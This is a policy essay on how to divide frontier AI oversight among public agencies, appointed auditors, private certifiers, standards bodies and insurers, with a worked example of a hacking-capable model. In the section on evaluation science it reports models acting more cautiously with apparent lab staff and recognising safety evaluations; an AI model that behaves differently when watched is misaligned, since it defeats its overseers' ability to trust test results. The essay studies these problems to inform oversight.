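A law could also give evaluators a right of access, so that a developer couldn't end an awkward check halfway through. Redactions are harder to regulate, because some are justified. Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A legislature could let a public official read the full text and reject redactions that lack a good reason. That official would need excellent security, some technical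 knowledge and no incentive to please the company or the White House.

A law could also address developers' control over who evaluates them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outsiders they have selected. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally, as Gujarat did for pollution audits. But few people can evaluate a frontier model, a shortage Gujarat did not face in finding people to measure smoke.

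More money can't quickly increase the number of people qualified to oversee frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can audit that role. By this standard, two and a half people could cover only a small part of a frontier developer. Higher salaries would help a public body compete for existing experts, but hiring them from METR or the UK institute wouldn't increase the total supply.

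### The limits of evaluation science

Even a well-funded body with complete access would struggle to answer some of the most important questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works in the field at METR, argues that research on the risk of losing control of AI systems is too immature for much "verifying" or "auditing". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on tests of its behaviour because its training taught it to pass them, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

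METR's work at Anthropic supports her point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it meant as a whole. If Anthropic had published everything, outsiders could have made better arguments about the acceleration, but they probably still wouldn't have agreed on a number. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative because the models already solve most of their tasks.

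Models can also behave differently when they recognise who is testing them. In August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that varied the user's apparent identity but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such signs are no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Government testers have no obvious advantage over private ones here, and models may recognise a developer's own staff most easily.

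Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy good methods, scientists outside the industry could form their own opinions, and readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard because of the redactions. A law could require more disclosure within a year or so, but researchers would still have to invent better tests, and they disagree about where to start. Chiodo wants to observe models without the models detecting it. Steinhardt isn't convinced by sampling interactions at random, because it doesn't help evaluators anticipate new problems.

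## What do allocation tests recommend for frontier AI?

In their 2024 study of nine auditing regimes, Stein and colleagues looked for features the more publicly run regimes shared, then asked whether frontier AI has the same features.

### Nine auditing regimes

Eight of the regimes are American and one is European. They cover civil aircraft, radio-frequency devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, military contractors and power grids. Stein and colleagues chose sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that have many patent filings, because they wanted industries that change quickly.

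They rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors. Most of these factors are hard to measure directly, so they used rough proxies, such as salaries to estimate how scarce skills are. The table shows the proxies and the ratings for cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear plant cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international standards, and the share still in draft | Medium: over 2,000 pages, less than half in draft |
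| Potential harm to outsiders | National Risk Register | High: "catastrophic" |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium: inspections and simulations |
| Sensitivity of information | Official secrecy classification | High: "restricted" |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High: 1,500 |
| Scarcity of skills | Typical salary | Medium: $122,000 |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | High: 43 million |

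The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The top four factors in the table make up what the study calls criticality.

These ratings determine what an industry needs from its auditors. Stein and colleagues compare four types:

- Public bodies are the most independent and can have legal powers and security clearances, but they are slow to expand.
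- Publicly appointed auditors are specialists whom a public body selects. They do careful work because they want the public body to select them again, though the selection process takes time.
- Auditors whom the company selects are flexible and often expert, but they may be lenient in order to keep the client.
- Internal auditors know the product best and have full access, but they work for the company.

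An attack on a nuclear plant's computers could cause a catastrophe, and an auditor would see details that could help an attacker. The plant therefore needs an independent auditor, even if a private one would be quicker. The industry has few companies, so a public agency can handle the audits, and heavy press coverage of nuclear risks makes it easier for the agency to build its staff. The actual arrangement fits these needs. All types of auditor help develop the audits. Public bodies and plant staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it and check the auditors.

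### Choosing an auditor in three steps

Across the nine regimes, public bodies did more of the work where criticality and market concentration were higher. From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derived a three-step logic for AI:

1. Criticality: if an audit is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. A developer should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
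2. Efficiency: ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits and the information isn't sensitive.
3. Suitable auditor: pick the type whose strengths match what the audit needs.

The steps apply to each kind of audit separately, so one developer may need several types of auditor. A governance audit examines a company's procedures, such as its rules on who may approve a release. A security audit checks whether someone could steal the model. Model evaluations range from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to adversarial tests, in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test also examines its inner workings, and a grey-box test is in between.

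Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. They suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests such as benchmarks, while a public body accredited them and penalised poor work.

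Even with this help, the public body might need hundreds of audit staff, an estimate the study bases on staffing in other industries. It counts about 1,820 people doing such work at the FAA, or 29 per billion dollars of the industry's $63 billion revenue. American generative AI had revenue of about $25 billion, so the same ratio gives roughly 720 people. The medical device ratio gives about 160 and the nuclear cybersecurity ratio about 1,670, but the nuclear ratio is based on just 36 people and roughly half a billion dollars of revenue, so a small error in either number would change it a lot. Revenue is also a doubtful guide to workload, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled, the aviation ratio would give 2,900 people even if developers released no more models than before.

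They also estimated that running automated benchmarks on one model would occupy one to three people for a week, and that expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks prove serious.

### Weaknesses of the study

Stein and colleagues describe how existing regimes work, but they say they didn't measure whether those regimes work well. They assume that auditing is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. If an industry has had the wrong auditors for decades, they would count that as evidence for giving AI the same kind. They also acknowledge that some of the arrangements may be explained by politics or by which department happened to employ the experts. Their descriptions are debatable too. They place aviation among the most public regimes, but Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of its aircraft.

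The proxies are rough too. The rating for medical software's potential harm comes from an entry on accidents involving dangerous goods. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants got more than three times as many news results as planes did, which probably reflects the search terms more than public concern. The main text describes audit information about radio devices as less sensitive, while the appendix rates it "high".

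The biggest problem for AI is that its ratings are so uncertain. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.7, slightly below power-grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, higher than any of the nine regimes. The private sector does most of the auditing at one end of that range, and the state does at the other. Most of the study's advice therefore depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which a government can't learn from the study. Its most useful idea is that a government can treat a test for biological weapons differently from a check of who signs the release form.

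### When should officials have discretion?

The three-step logic ends with the auditor's judgement, so it does not cover how to respond to a bad result. One answer is regulatory supervision, in which officials can demand a company's private information and decide for themselves how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, can interview staff at every level and require changes when they notice a worrying pattern.

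Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if three conditions hold:

- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could achieve the objective.

He thinks frontier AI meets all of them. Fixed rules would soon be out of date, and Shavell's criteria suggest that lawsuits would be a weak substitute where the harm could exceed a developer's assets. In a shorter piece, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills explains how supervision could work. A law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by reading reports and spreading good safety practices between companies. If they found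 a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. They could also learn about powerful models that a company was using only internally.

Supervision takes a large staff. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. At the Federal Reserve's rate, six companies would need 90 to 120 supervisors, which is near the low end of Stein and colleagues' estimate.

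The main danger is capture, because supervisors have wide discretion, meet the same people constantly, and do much of their work in secret. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. Supervisors can also examine one issue across all the companies at once, which makes it easier to notice if one is getting special treatment.

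It is also hard to tell whether supervisors are doing a good job. Tarullo (2026) notes that Congress has never specified how safe American banks should be. Banks cannot lend without taking some risk, so supervisors decide for themselves which practices go too far, and critics can blame almost any bank failure on them. AI supervisors would have the same problem, and they would also lack the widely accepted measures of risk that banking has. The essay on dedicated supervision argues that the lack of such measures strengthens the case for flexible oversight over fixed rules. That seems right, but the same lack makes a lazy or biased supervisor harder to catch, which weakens the claim that the benefits of discretion outweigh its risks.

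Wills's conditions also have a gap. If neither supervision nor any other approach can work, his test rules out supervision without providing an alternative. A government in that position would have to compare several bad options, as Komesar recommends, or improve the supervisors.

### Judging oversight by political theory

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses six standards from political theory to judge the democratic authority of AI governance arrangements as well as their performance. It rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each standard.

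| Standard | Question | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it justify its decisions publicly, in terms that people subject to them could accept? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Must those it oversees explain themselves to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
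| Corrigibility | Can an outside authority correct or stop the AI system? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Can it cope if one part fails? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |

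The UK institute publishes its evaluations but can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. No law created it, and ministers shifted its mandate twice in 15 months. The EU AI Act has a stronger democratic basis, but Rost found that in early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities they needed. Voluntary commitments do worst because the developers choose the standards, run the tests and interpret the results.

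Rost rates US regulation of AI medical devices as strong on both accountability and corrigibility. The Food and Drug Administration can recall a device, and it can agree with the manufacturer in advance on which later changes won't need a new review. Rost suggests similar advance agreements for frontier models, so that only changes outside the agreed limits would require an outside evaluation.

Some of the standards require more understanding of the technology than others. An official can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works, so good laws can still improve corrigibility. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to achieve, because people can't easily accept or contest a decision whose reasons they can't follow. Disclosure may not help if a model behaves differently during a test, and Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety evaluations with nearly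 80% accuracy.

Rost made all these ratings alone, and he says other analysts could reasonably disagree with the borderline ones. The rating of voluntary commitments on corrigibility looks too generous, because the question is about outside authority but Rost credits developers for being able to correct their own systems. He acknowledges that a reviewer might prefer "failing". His six cases can't show whether oversight gets worse because the AI is more capable or because the institutions are newer and weaker.

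Rost's ratings are also hard to use for allocation because they cover whole arrangements, while allocation assigns individual functions. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it can't stop a release, but a testing body doesn't need that power if another public body has it and acts on the test results. Rost's standards are therefore more useful for checking a complete division of labour than for choosing who should do a particular job.

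### Example: a model that could help hackers

Suppose an American developer has finished a model that, in the company's own tests, broke into a realistic copy of a hospital's network. The company wants to sell access to anyone. Security staff could use the model to find and fix weaknesses, but criminals could use it to shut down hospitals. Anthropic faced a similar decision about its model Mythos in April 2026. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Anthropic gave supervised access to selected partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems.

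The government already has some access to such models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major American frontier developer had agreed to voluntary testing before release by May 2026. ExecutiveGov adds that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

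In June a presidential order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Under the order, a developer may submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order doesn't require a licence.

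The table shows how each test would allocate the work. Rost doesn't assign functions himself, so his column lists what would satisfy his standards.

| Function | Stein and colleagues | Wills | Rost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Not covered | Lawmakers define the scope, and supervisors fill in the details | An elected body that gives public reasons |
| Writing the standard | Public and private experts together | Supervisors, who adjust their expectations as they learn | An open process that the developer doesn't control |
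| Gathering evidence | Public testers and appointed experts, with the developer's help | Supervisors with a right to the developer's information | Somebody independent of the developer |
| Judging the evidence | A public body or its appointees | Supervisors, often in confidence | An independent body that explains its decision |
| Enforcing | Not covered | Supervisors, who can delay, change or stop the release | An authority that can stop the release, with a right of appeal |
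| Supervising the overseers | A public body | Other agencies and peer reviewers | Several bodies, so that one failure isn't fatal |

Under the three-step logic, this evaluation is clearly critical because an attack could harm thousands of outsiders, nobody knows exactly what the model can do, expert testing takes weeks, and the results may include working methods of attack. Government specialists should therefore lead the adversarial testing and judge the results. A private firm could run the routine benchmarks, and an accounting firm could check whether the developer followed its own release procedure.

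Wills's test would probably allow supervision in principle. A hospital may never discover which model helped its attacker, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to be careful. A fixed rule wouldn't work well either, because there is no agreed limit on how much hacking skill a model should have. Supervisors could choose something between approval and a ban, such as giving hospitals a month to use the model before anyone else gets it. That flexibility is the best argument for discretion, since a long delay would also keep a useful tool from the hospital's defenders.

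The current arrangement falls well short of Rost's standards. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House completed its framework for testing hacking abilities in August. But the administration still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People can't judge whether the framework accepts too much risk if they can't read it. A small hospital that isn't on the list of trusted partners also has no way to challenge its exclusion, even though it is exposed to the same attacks as a large bank.

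Under all the tests, the developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model, although its help is needed to collect evidence. Wills and Rost also want somebody to be able to stop the release. A voluntary agreement is a poor basis for that power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a contract with a developer "binds least when it matters most", because a company that faces the loss of years of work can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs a law.

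The government can put pressure on developers without such a law. Claims Journal (2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models in June, and that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request. This makes the system easier to correct than the word "voluntary" suggests. But an official who can restrict a model without a published standard can also favour one company over another, which is the kind of arbitrary power that Rost's principle of non-domination is meant to prevent.

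The sharpest disagreement is about this sort of discretion. Wills wants supervisors to adapt to what they learn, often in confidence, while Rost wants decisions that outsiders can understand and contest. A law could partly satisfy both by requiring supervisors to publish their criteria and reasons, but to disclose working attack methods only to a court or a second agency with security clearance. Supervisors would still have discretion over what to investigate, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

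### What would change the answer?

The allocation above assumes that the public agency is competent, which is doubtful in 2026. At the $182,000 salary that Stein and colleagues found for a deep-learning engineer, the American centre's $10 million budget would pay for about 55 people, with nothing left for computers. Adversarial testing of this model could need 10 to 100 people for the full 30 days. If two developers submitted models in the same month, the centre might have to test both poorly.

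A weak agency affects each test's recommendation differently. Under the three-step logic, testing would shift to government-appointed experts, and governments should build their own expertise by taking part in audits. Supervision fails Wills's test until the agency is good enough to make it work. Rost's standards still favour a public power to stop a release, because that power depends more on law than on technical skill. For example, a weak agency could suspend a release automatically if two appointed evaluators both found a serious danger. It would sometimes suspend a harmless model, but it wouldn't need to settle every technical question itself.

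Having more developers would matter mainly because it would increase supervisors' workload. Stein and colleagues assume six companies, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each, which gives a Herfindahl index of 1,875. With 40 equal companies, the index would be 250, and dedicated supervision at the Federal Reserve's staffing rate would need 600 to 800 people instead of 90 to 120. Under the three-step logic, private evaluators would then do more of the testing. But the hacking model would be just as dangerous, so the government should still choose the evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Supervisors could concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and leave the rest to ordinary rules.

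Standardised tests would change the answer most. If researchers had a reliable set of hacking tasks and agreed on a score above which a model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, private firms could run the test cheaply. Supervision would then fail Wills's requirement that nothing else can work, because a simple rule about the score would be enough for this risk. The decision would also be easier to explain to the public, although an elected body would still have to decide which score was acceptable.

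The three-step logic might then let the developer choose its own tester. That seems too trusting, because auditors hired by factories in Gujarat often misreported smoke measurements even though the test was standard. A standard test makes a false result easier to detect only if somebody repeats the test.

Tests for hacking are still far from that standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for these risks can be challenging. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan for regulation, finds that most of what such a regime would need to function doesn't exist yet, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments.

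Standardisation could also make a test less reliable. If the tasks are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may recognise them. If they are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test is fair. Schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam paper, and a hacking test could do something similar. But the result would show only how the model did on those tasks when it was tested. A model that fails to break into the test network may still be able to break into a real hospital's if a skilled attacker finds a better way to use it.

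## Who argues for which division of frontier AI oversight?

Nearly every plan for overseeing frontier AI gives some jobs to private bodies and others to the state. The plans differ because their supporters disagree about who can do each job well and what would make developers cooperate.

| Proposal | Who sets goals | Who writes standards | Who checks | Who enforces | Why developers comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
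| Regulatory markets | Government | Licensed private regulators | The same regulators | The same regulators, which can lose their licences | The law makes them hire a regulator |
| Opt-in certification | The legislature, broadly | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies | The same bodies, by withdrawing certificates | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Independent verification | Government | Licensed verifiers, who design the tests | The same verifiers | Courts, insurers and customers | A certificate helps in court and in sales |
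| Voluntary standards | Standards bodies | Standards bodies | Firms or outside testers | Mainly customers and courts | Demand, and fear of lawsuits or a stricter law |
| Mandatory insurance | Government, partly through minimum cover | Insurers, in their policies | Insurers or evaluators they hire | Insurers, by raising prices or refusing cover | The law requires cover |
| Public supervision | The legislature | Public supervisors | Public supervisors | Public supervisors | Legal orders |

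### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a regulatory market for AI in a 2023 paper. The government would license several private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) quotes the paper's main points. Developers would compare regulators by cost and efficiency, and could switch. The regulators would write rules, monitor their clients and punish violations. Hadfield and Clark expected them to invent new regulatory methods that use AI.

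The government would choose the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. This suits a government that knows how much harm its citizens will tolerate but doesn't know how to make a model safe. Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting the target.

That works only if somebody can tell when a regulator has missed the target. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) doubt that AI has outcomes as easy to measure as air pollution. The risk of rare catastrophes is especially hard to measure. Suppose one regulator keeps its clients' yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a lax competitor allows 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 90% chance. Developers will probably have noticed much sooner that the lax regulator is cheaper.

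A later essay by Hadfield and Freedman, *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, proposes that private verifiers show in advance that their methods are independent and adequate. They could lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete. The government then wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But officials need more technical skill to judge a method than to count accidents, so this approach reduces the state's need for expertise less than the original idea suggests.

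### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies certify AI developers. A legislature would set up a commission of officials and outside experts to license these bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit the developers that opt in once a year. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to hurt somebody, the victim couldn't sue the developer in tort (a private claim for injury or damage). The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as letting one escape during a test.

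Ball thinks courts are badly suited to writing the first rules for AI. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, and the facts of the first case would shape the law for everyone. He also compares AI to the telephone network. If somebody uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company.

Since developers choose their certifiers, they might all pick the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is collective punishment, in which the commission can revoke the licence of a certifier it finds negligent, and all the certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that is lenient with others. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument", and it may be too severe to work as a deterrent. If the three largest developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because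 of one company's failure, so they could reasonably doubt that the commission would do it.

Ball suggests that the legislature could also limit full protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher who admires much of the plan, thinks it is weakest in the extreme cases that matter most. His *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* argues that a company about to release a technology it expects to transform the world won't worry much about a later lawsuit. Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 billion less from a new model if certification delays it by two months, and sees a 1% chance that a customer will use the model to do $100 billion of damage. Even if the developer could pay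 for all that damage, protection from the lawsuit is worth only $1 billion, so it will skip certification. No private body can then stop the release, because the developer isn't its client.

Ball says AI governance should aim for "a modicum of order" rather than absolute control. The safeguards he considers useful include giving models to the government for national security tests before release. His modest aim is a fair reply to anyone who wants one scheme to do everything, but it leaves out the extreme cases, which Leicht thinks the government has to handle. To recognise an unusually dangerous model, government staff would have to examine ordinary frontier models too, so they would need much the same skills as the private bodies. Leicht can accept this duplication, but he fears that politicians will neglect the public experts as long as the private scheme seems to be working.

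National security concerns could also undermine the market for certification. Developers might persuade the government that their most sensitive models are too secret for a private auditor. The government could instead make private auditors meet strict security standards, but Leicht points out that the expense would keep out new competitors.

### The technical gap and the democratic gap

Hadfield wrote her later essay with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield and Freedman distinguish two problems. The technical gap is that officials don't know enough to turn a public demand for safe AI into workable requirements. The democratic gap is that unelected companies decide which risks everyone else must accept. They argue that private bodies can close the technical gap, but only a government can close the democratic one.

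Hadfield and Freedman support their argument with examples from earlier technologies. American railways agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signals, and private bodies coordinated the internet's technical rules across borders. But the internet bodies couldn't deal with harmful content or misinformation, and FINRA polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a public agency. They conclude that only a government can set minimum rules for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and license the overseers.

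Under the plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the government defines acceptable outcomes for dangers such as biological weapons or self-harm. Several IVOs compete for licences, and design and run the tests. A bill in Ohio would presume that a developer who submitted to verification had taken reasonable care, which would make it harder for victims to win in court. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unverified ones.

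Certification is voluntary in Fathom's outline of the model, which fits badly with the argument for the model. Hadfield and Freedman say that careful developers need a compulsory minimum so that careless ones can't undercut them, but a careless developer could choose not to seek certification. A legislature can fix this by making verification compulsory, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

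The two gaps are also harder to separate than the argument implies. Mueller and Yoo point out that a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable. A test for help with biological weapons contains a similar judgement. An IVO that gives its experts one week instead of four to get dangerous advice out of a model accepts a higher chance of missing something, so this seemingly technical choice exposes the public to more risk.

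Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three plans. Two would have CAISI, the US testing centre, set safety outcomes. The third, OpenAI's, would have CAISI set only the auditing method and would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom prefers outcomes because they settle what counts as safe enough. The government could also specify how hard an independent verification organisation must try to make a model misbehave, but it would then need some of the technical knowledge it supposedly lacks.

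Hadfield and Freedman also cite a Quinnipiac survey in which nearly 70% of American adults said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. This is decent evidence of a democratic gap, but it doesn't show that people would prefer licensed IVOs to an agency.

### Voluntary standards as a second-best choice

Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, want the government to do less. Under their plan, companies, engineers, academics and public-interest groups would negotiate specifications by consensus in standards bodies, and firms would decide whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" approach. Following Demsetz and Komesar, they argue that it has to be better than the real alternatives, not an ideal one.

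They expect firms to comply because customers may demand it, courts may treat it as evidence of reasonable care, and the government may pass a stricter law if firms behave badly. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish a firm that falsely claims to follow a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts ask what is reasonable and not just what is common. But Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice mostly compare a firm with the best practice in its industry. If so, an industry that writes modest standards for itself may also lower what courts expect of it.

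The best evidence in Mueller and Yoo's article shows how quickly AI can outdate proposed laws. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and legislators had to rework the draft. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation.

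These episodes show that fixed technical rules go out of date quickly. That alone is not a reason to make standards voluntary, because a state can enforce a private code, as American states do for boilers. Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and leave out such combinations.

Earlier digital standards are also probably not a good guide to preventing catastrophes. Laptop makers have an immediate reason to follow the Wi-Fi standard, because their laptops couldn't join a Wi-Fi network otherwise, but a model that doesn't meet a standard on biological weapons works just as well for ordinary customers. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards will cost firms money without an obvious benefit, and that AI depends less on worldwide uniformity than the internet does. They suggest that public anger and the threat of regulation would make up for this, but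 they don't discuss catastrophic risk separately.

The internet's engineers also learned by trial and error. They approved only protocols that already worked, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s these beat a rival design that had been planned in advance and had the support of many governments. If an early protocol lost messages, the engineers could fix it, but trial and error is too dangerous a way to learn which safeguards prevent a pandemic. Mueller and Yoo rightly reply that a standard written too early may give only an illusion of safety, but this applies to voluntary standards too.

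Large companies can also afford full-time staff to influence standards, while public-interest groups often can't. Mueller and Yoo admit that even reading the main international standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs. They propose paying some groups to take part and requiring agreement within each category of participants, so that companies couldn't win by outnumbering their critics. This would help, but it would also slow the process, and speed is one of the main reasons for using standards bodies.

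### Insurers as referees

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that private experts should do the technical work but objects that developers would usually choose and pay them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that issued securities could shop for a favourable rating, so competition pushed the agencies to be lenient. The audits in Gujarat failed for much the same reason.

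Supporters of IVOs answer that the government can revoke the licence of a lenient verifier. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements. If they had it, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

Weil finds a better model in the early history of Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and wanted honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which Weil thinks works because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually the manufacturer's customers. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

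Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess developers, perhaps with outside evaluators' help, and could demand safety measures as a condition of cover. They would reassess a developer whenever it made a big change, such as starting a major training run or letting anyone download a model. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money.

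A pooled fund is another way to address the same conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the fund, rather than individual companies, select and pay assessors. This approach wouldn't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe, but an assessor who missed a danger would have less to lose than an insurer.

### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

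Insurers have often sold cover for new risks before they had much experience of losses. Weil mentions satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors, and argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to take on the risk. This shows that insurers may be willing to sell cover, but not that their prices will be accurate.

Many insurers currently aren't willing to cover catastrophic AI risks. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might provide coverage up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but says it did not finance his study.

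A premium of 6% to 10% would cover the maximum payout once every 10 to 17 years. Insurers probably charge this much because they don't know what to expect, rather than because they expect catastrophes that often. Weil sees an advantage in the extra charge, because developers can reduce it by making their models easier to evaluate, which discourages secrecy.

Insurers would first need a reliable way to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and two other insurers have asked American regulators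 for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification has to come first because insurers have no trusted basis for assessing catastrophic risks. If so, insurers would need to hire the verifiers that insurance was meant to replace, and somebody would still have to develop good tests.

The size of the losses causes a worse problem, which better tests can't solve. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model will cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that its developer has $2 billion of insurance. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the insurer's expected loss by only $1 million, so the insurer has no reason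 to insist on it.

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect such extreme risks, because an insurer can't pay for them either. He answers in part that many precautions prevent small accidents as well as large ones. Suppose the same $50 million precaution also halves a 10% yearly chance of an ordinary accident costing $1 billion. It then saves the insurer another $50 million, for a total of $51 million, which is just enough to make it worth demanding. Better security against the theft of models could plausibly do both. A precaution that helps only against catastrophes, such as screening requests about unusually dangerous viruses, would still save the insurer just $1 million.

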